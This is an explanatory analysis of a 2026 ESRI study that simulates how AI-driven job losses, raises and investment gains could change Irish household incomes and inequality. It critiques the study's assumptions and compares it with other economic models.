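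*Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest attempts to combine AI's gains and losses by household. The study, from the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) in Dublin and the Irish Department of Finance, estimates how AI could affect Irish incomes under stated assumptions, rather than how it has affected them so far.

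### Three changes to Irish incomes

Doorley and colleagues took a 2022 survey of Irish households, raised the incomes to 2025 levels and applied the tax and welfare rules of 2025. Their central scenario makes three changes:

1. Seven percent of jobs disappear, and the people who held them stay unemployed for more than nine months.
2. Pay rises by an average of 2.6 percent for people who keep their jobs.
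3. The return on savings and investments rises by 0.4 percentage points.

The 7 percent comes from Briggs and Kodnani, who assumed in 2023 that AI would replace every American job with at least half its tasks exposed to automation. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates an effect of about 1 percent. Doorley and colleagues acknowledge that their central scenario could be an upper bound. In the launch slides, *AI & income inequality in Ireland* (2026), they describe it as a short-term shock, before displaced workers find new jobs.

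The first two numbers largely settle whether the average household gains or loses. If the people who lose their jobs earned average pay, total pay changes by

(1 − 0.07) × (1 + 0.026) − 1 ≈ −4.6 percent.

With the same raise, total pay would stay level if 2.5 percent of jobs disappeared and grow by 1.6 percent if only 1 percent did. The average loss in the Irish results therefore comes mostly from assuming that 7 percent of jobs disappear. Doorley and colleagues also ran about 50 other combinations, with job losses of up to 10 percent and raises of up to 5 percent. Average household income stayed the same when job losses and raises were both moderate and of similar size.

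### How 7 percent becomes 18 percent for clerks

To spread the job losses over occupations, Doorley and colleagues used an exposure score based on how well AI can perform the abilities each job needs. The score is lower for jobs in which AI seems more likely to assist people than to replace them, for example because the work takes long training or involves responsibility for other people's health. They averaged the scores within 39 occupation groups and rescaled them so that the lowest became zero. Each group's job-loss rate is then

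7% × group's score ÷ average score across all jobs.

The average is about 1.49. General and keyboard clerks, the most exposed group, score 3.83, so their rate is 7% × 3.83 / 1.49, or 18 percent. Health professionals score zero, so none of them lose their jobs.

The formula gives health professionals zero job losses because they scored lowest and rescaling sets the lowest score to zero. It doesn't show that AI can't replace any of them. The last column of the table shows the same formula's results with the original scores.

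| Occupation group | Original score | Rescaled score | Published job-loss rate | Rate from original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 5.67 | 3.83 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Information technology professionals | 5.20 | 2.90 | 13.7% | 8.1% |
| Business and administration professionals | 4.96 | 2.43 | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| Sales workers | 4.69 | 1.90 | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Teaching professionals | 4.29 | 1.11 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
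| Building trades workers | 3.80 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Health professionals | 3.73 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 5.8% |

Neither set of rates is right, because the original scale has no natural zero either. The scores can rank occupations, but they can't show that one job is twice as likely to disappear as another. Doorley and colleagues warn that the index is only a relative measure. For Ireland's 103,000 health professionals, one scale gives no job losses and the other gives about 6,000.

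The rescaling also shifts job losses towards richer households, because it stretches the differences between scores and better-paid occupations tend to have higher scores. When Doorley and colleagues gave every occupation the same job losses and raises, high-income households lost less than in the central scenario. Using a different exposure index barely changed the results.

General and keyboard clerks have the highest rate of job loss, at 18 percent, but Ireland has only about 15,000 of them, so they lose about 2,700 jobs. Business and administration professionals lose almost 18,000 jobs at a rate of 11.4 percent. The published rate of 17.3 percent for street sales and service workers probably reflects a problem in converting British occupation codes to international ones, but Ireland has almost no employees in that group, so it barely affects the results.

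The model randomly selects who loses their job within each group, and Doorley and colleagues averaged the results of 50 such draws. A 23-year-old therefore faces the same risk as a 50-year-old in the same group, although American payroll data show the shortfall in exposed occupations only among young workers.

### Raises and investment income

The model spreads the raises similarly. Each group has a score for *complementarity*, meaning how well AI can assist people in that job, and its raise is 2.6 percent times that score divided by the average score. For people who keep their jobs, pay rises by 2.2 to 2.8 percent across the income deciles. Doorley and colleagues don't describe setting the lowest complementarity score to zero, which may be one reason the raises are much more even than the job losses.

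The 2.6 percent figure is a high estimate of workers' wage gains. Doorley and colleagues describe it both as growth in productivity and as a change in wages, so they in effect assume that employers pass the whole gain on to workers. The Danish payroll study estimated an effect on pay of about zero.

The model assumes that savings and investments earned 1.005 percent before AI, the average rate on longer-term Irish bank deposits in 2022. Raising that return by 0.4 percentage points, to 1.405 percent, increases a household's interest, dividends and similar income by 40 percent.

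Applying the deposit rate to shares can overstate a household's gains. Suppose a household receives €1,000 a year in dividends. At a return of 1.005 percent, the model calculates that it owns about €99,500 of investments, so a 0.4-point rise in the return adds €398 a year. If the shares actually pay 4 percent, the household owns only €25,000 of shares and gains €100. But the survey captures the richest 1 percent poorly, so it probably misses some of the largest gains.

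Total capital income rose by about 2 percent in the poorest deciles, 13 percent in the middle and almost 30 percent at the top. Doorley and colleagues attribute this pattern to the concentration of capital income among the rich. But concentration alone doesn't produce different percentages if everyone's investment income rises by 40 percent. A more likely reason is that rent, which the model leaves unchanged, makes up a larger share of poorer households' capital income.

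### Results after taxes and benefits

Richer households lose more on average in the central scenario. *Market income* is pay, private pensions and capital income before taxes and benefits. The table shows the change in market income as a share of disposable income.

| | Bottom of the distribution | Top of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | 0.7–0.8% (deciles 1 and 2) | 5.1–5.3% (deciles 9 and 10) |
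| Change in market income | −1% (decile 1) | −6% (decile 9) |
| Part absorbed by taxes and benefits | Almost all | About half |

The first row counts everyone in the decile, including pensioners and people who were already unemployed. Poor households contain fewer workers, so they have fewer jobs to lose. The ninth decile ends up with about 3 percent less disposable income. The tenth loses slightly less market income than the ninth because it gains more from investments.

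The part that taxes and benefits absorb is

1 − fall in disposable income ÷ fall in market income.

Suppose a manager earns €70,000, pays €21,000 in tax and social contributions, and takes home €49,000. She loses her job and receives €14,000 in benefits. Her market income falls by €70,000 but her disposable income falls by only €35,000, so the tax and benefit system has absorbed half of the loss, mostly through the tax and contributions she no longer pays.

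The same AI shock would hurt households more in countries where taxes and benefits offset less of the lost income. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated rises in unemployment in all 27 European Union countries for the European Commission. On average, taxes and benefits offset about 44 percent of the lost market income, ranging from 17 percent in Bulgaria to 61 percent in Belgium. Lower taxes and social contributions accounted for 70 percent of this offset, and benefits accounted for the rest.

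They also found that, across the EU, the system absorbs about the same share of losses for rich and poor people of working age. The Irish result, in which poor households are almost completely protected, looks different partly because Doorley and colleagues first subtract raises and investment gains from the job losses. The poorest decile's net loss is only 1 percent, so a small increase in benefits can cancel most of it. A low-paid worker who loses a job can still be much poorer.

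The government bears the losses that taxes and benefits absorb, because it collects less tax and pays more welfare. Across the Irish scenarios, its net revenue from income tax and social contributions, after welfare spending, changes by between a fall of nearly a quarter and a rise of 14 percent. If revenue falls, someone eventually has to pay higher taxes or accept poorer public services. A complete incidence analysis would assign that cost to households too, but the Irish study doesn't.

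### Why inequality rises although the rich lose most

Inequality rises in every scenario that Doorley and colleagues ran, even though richer deciles lose more. The Gini index of disposable income increases by between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Ten households each have an income of €20,000 a year, and another ten each have €60,000, which gives a Gini index of 0.25. One of the richer households then loses its only job and its income falls to €15,000, while the other nine gain 2 percent. The average income of the originally richer group falls by 5.7 percent, and the poorer group's doesn't change.

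| | Average income of the originally richer group | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €60,000 | 0.25 |
| One household falls to €15,000 and nine gain 2% | €56,580 | 0.27 |
| All ten lose 5.7% | €56,580 | 0.24 |

In the last two rows, the same group loses the same total amount, but inequality rises when one household bears the whole loss and falls when all ten share it.

The results by decile show who bears the loss, because they group households by their income before AI. The Gini index ranks households again by their new incomes to measure how unequal incomes have become. An analyst who saw only the averages by decile might wrongly conclude that AI makes incomes more equal.

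Larger raises can increase inequality in these scenarios because they widen the gap between people who keep their jobs and people who lose them. The Gini index rose most in a scenario with high unemployment and high raises, and least with investment gains alone. Every scenario includes those gains, so the finding that inequality always rises depends partly on them.

Other income in the household reduces this effect. In the example, if a partner's pay and some benefits kept the unlucky household at €40,000, the Gini index would rise only to 0.26. In *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*, Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023) used microsimulation to study industrial robots in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018. Robots reduced the relative pay and employment of exposed groups but had only minor effects on income inequality. Households with several sources of earnings, together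 with taxes and welfare, absorbed most of the shock.

Households may be less able to spread the risk from AI, because partners often do similar work. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) found that, in British data, people in exposed occupations tend to live with others in exposed occupations. The Irish simulation independently picks who loses their job within each occupation, so it allows for partners having similar jobs but not for the same event hitting both. If each partner in a couple has a 10 percent risk of losing their job and the risks are unrelated, both lose their jobs in 1 percent of such couples. If both depend on the same employer, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. The average loss would be the same, but many more households would have no earnings.

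### Models that reach other answers

Other economists have built models in which AI narrows pay gaps or helps poorer people most. Rockall and colleagues modelled British workers and owners of capital. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) modelled how Americans choose occupations and learn skills. In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) also used American data and focused on how workers move between occupations.

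| Model | Average effect | Effect on inequality | Employment | Gains to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorley and colleagues | Household income falls in the central scenario | Gini index of disposable income up 0.3 to 1.2 points | Falls by assumption | Included |
| Rockall and colleagues | Output up 10.6%, pay up 0.2% | Gini index of pay down 1.7 points, of wealth up 7.2 points | Fixed | Included |
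| Althoff and Reichardt | Pay up 28% | Ratio of high to low pay down 24% | No unemployment | Left out |
| Carpena and Galle | Real income up 8.7% | Slightly larger percentage gains for poorer groups | Rises | Left out |

These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of inequality. Pay can become more equal while wealth becomes less equal. The remaining disagreement comes mainly from the models' different assumptions about people whose work AI takes over.

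#### Shared losses: Rockall and colleagues

In this model, AI takes over part of the work in exposed occupations, and pay there falls. About 60 percent of workers near the 90th percentile of income are in exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent near the 10th, so high earners lose the most and pay becomes more equal.

This result comes from assuming that everyone at the same income level shares the loss. The model has no unemployment and treats all the workers in each percentile as one group. This corresponds to the last row of the 20-household example, where the Gini index falls. If the same loss in pay came from a few people losing their jobs, earnings inequality could rise instead.

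Wealth becomes more unequal because AI raises the share of income that goes to capital, and the rich own most of the capital. Rockall and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that this share would rise by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as they attribute to automation between 1980 and 2014. They also assumed that people can't quickly build up enough new capital to bring returns back down.

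The results change considerably in other versions of the model, though wealth inequality rises in all of them. If AI makes high earners more productive at their remaining tasks, the Gini index of pay falls by only 0.2 points. If firms choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more of it, because replacing expensive workers saves more money. The Gini index of pay then falls by 3.9 points, and the Gini index of wealth rises by 13.7 points.

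#### Easier jobs: Althoff and Reichardt

Althoff and Reichardt model three ways AI can change work. It can make people faster, take over tasks completely, or lower the skill a task requires, which they call *simplification*. They estimate that a worker who falls one point short of a task's requirement, on a seven-point scale for one skill, is 4.3 percent less productive at it. If AI lowers the requirement by a point, that worker no longer has this disadvantage, while a colleague who was already qualified gains nothing. More people can then compete for skilled jobs, which holds down pay at the top.

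Simplification produces the whole fall in inequality; without it, inequality rises slightly in the model. The other two channels raise average pay, and simplification slightly reduces that gain because people learn less from easier work. The simplification assumption fits the early experiments in which weaker workers gained most. But if better AI reverses that pattern, as Benzell and Myers's model suggests it could, the main reason for expecting pay to become more equal would no longer hold.

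The 28 percent rise in average pay comes from the June 2026 version of Althoff and Reichardt's paper. An earlier version gave 21 percent. Both figures apply to a future in which adopting AI costs nothing. When they added adoption costs of 22 to 28 percent of a worker's output, highest for people who learn slowly, average pay rose by only 0.3 percent. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th still fell by 15 percent. With so little average gain, a fall that large almost certainly means that some better-paid workers lose.

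The estimates of these costs come from surveys of AI use in 2024. More people use AI at work now, so the costs have probably fallen, but nobody knows how close they are to zero. Until someone measures them better, the model can only give a wide range for average pay, from 0.3 to 28 percent.

#### Easy moves between jobs: Carpena and Galle

RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises Carpena and Galle's model for general readers. In the model, pay rises in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative workers. Americans who didn't finish high school gain about 9.3 percent, compared with 8.7 percent overall.

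In a simplified version of the model, the change in an occupation's pay relative to other occupations is

(σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × change in its relative costs,

where σ measures how easily AI can replace the workers, ψ how strongly demand grows when the product gets cheaper, and κ how easily workers move between occupations. Carpena and Galle set ψ at 1.34 and let σ vary from 0.9 to 3. In the jobs where AI replaces workers most easily, a 10 percent fall in relative costs lowers relative pay by about 2 percent if κ is 5.4, their estimate for young workers' moves between routine and other jobs. If κ is 1.4, their estimate for older workers, relative pay falls by about 5 percent. Easy movement spreads the loss over many occupations, so no group falls far behind.

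Several assumptions make the overall gain large. Carpena and Galle start from the experiment in which consultants worked 25 percent faster with GPT-4, and scale that gain to other occupations according to their exposure to AI. They also allow AI to raise employment. About 30 percent of the income gain comes from more people having jobs and another 20 percent from longer hours, so half of the gain comes from extra work, which reduces people's free time. The Irish scenario instead assumes that employment falls by 7 percent.

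The tendency for poorer groups to gain more in percentage terms is weak. The correlation between a group's initial income and its percentage gain is −0.27, so initial income explains only about 7 percent of the variation in these gains. Richer groups probably still gain more in dollars, because percentage gains are similar across groups. In the model, no owners profit from AI, because competition keeps its price equal to its cost.

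#### Workers who compete directly with AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for some workers. These workers have to compete with the price of AI, so their pay falls in absolute terms as AI gets better, even though the economy grows. People who build AI gain faster than the economy does, and people whose work AI neither replaces nor requires gain at the same rate as the economy. Workers in Carpena and Galle's model avoid such losses partly because AI never replaces anyone so completely in that model.

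Jackson and Kanik sort people by role, not income, so their model doesn't show whether poor households lose. The people who lose start near the top of the income distribution if AI replaces well-paid programmers, but much lower if it replaces customer service agents.

### Replacing assumptions with data

Analysts could now replace several of the Irish assumptions with evidence. Payroll records would be a better guide to job losses than exposure scores. An analyst could use the American data to set the losses of older workers to zero and test a range of losses for the young. The result would depend on whom young people live with. A graduate without work who lives with well-paid parents belongs to a rich household, while one who rents alone may be in the poorest decile.

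Surveys of AI use could improve estimates of how gains and losses are distributed across occupations. In the Irish scenario, 14.6 percent of customer services clerks lose their jobs. That group includes receptionists, although few American receptionists use AI for work. Low use doesn't rule out displacement, because an employer can install a system that answers the phone without the receptionist using it. Records of what employers install would therefore be more useful than worker surveys for estimating job losses, though the surveys would be more useful for estimating raises.

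The Danish payroll study supports raises of between zero and 2 percent. If an analyst used zero for both raises and job losses, only the investment gain would remain, and the Gini index would rise by 0.3 points. Nobody has measured whether AI has raised returns by 0.4 points, but better data on who would receive the gain already exist. Doorley and colleagues suggest using a European survey of household finances that separates types of assets.

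Microsimulation could also include gains that the Irish study leaves out. An analyst could add changes in prices, using data on each household's spending, and the value of using AI at home, which would require estimates by income group.

The hardest assumption to replace is that displaced workers find no new jobs. ESRI's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* acknowledges that it couldn't account for jobs that AI might create. To measure how quickly people recover, researchers would need to identify workers whom AI displaced and follow their household incomes for several years. Tax records could supply the incomes, but they don't record why a job ended.
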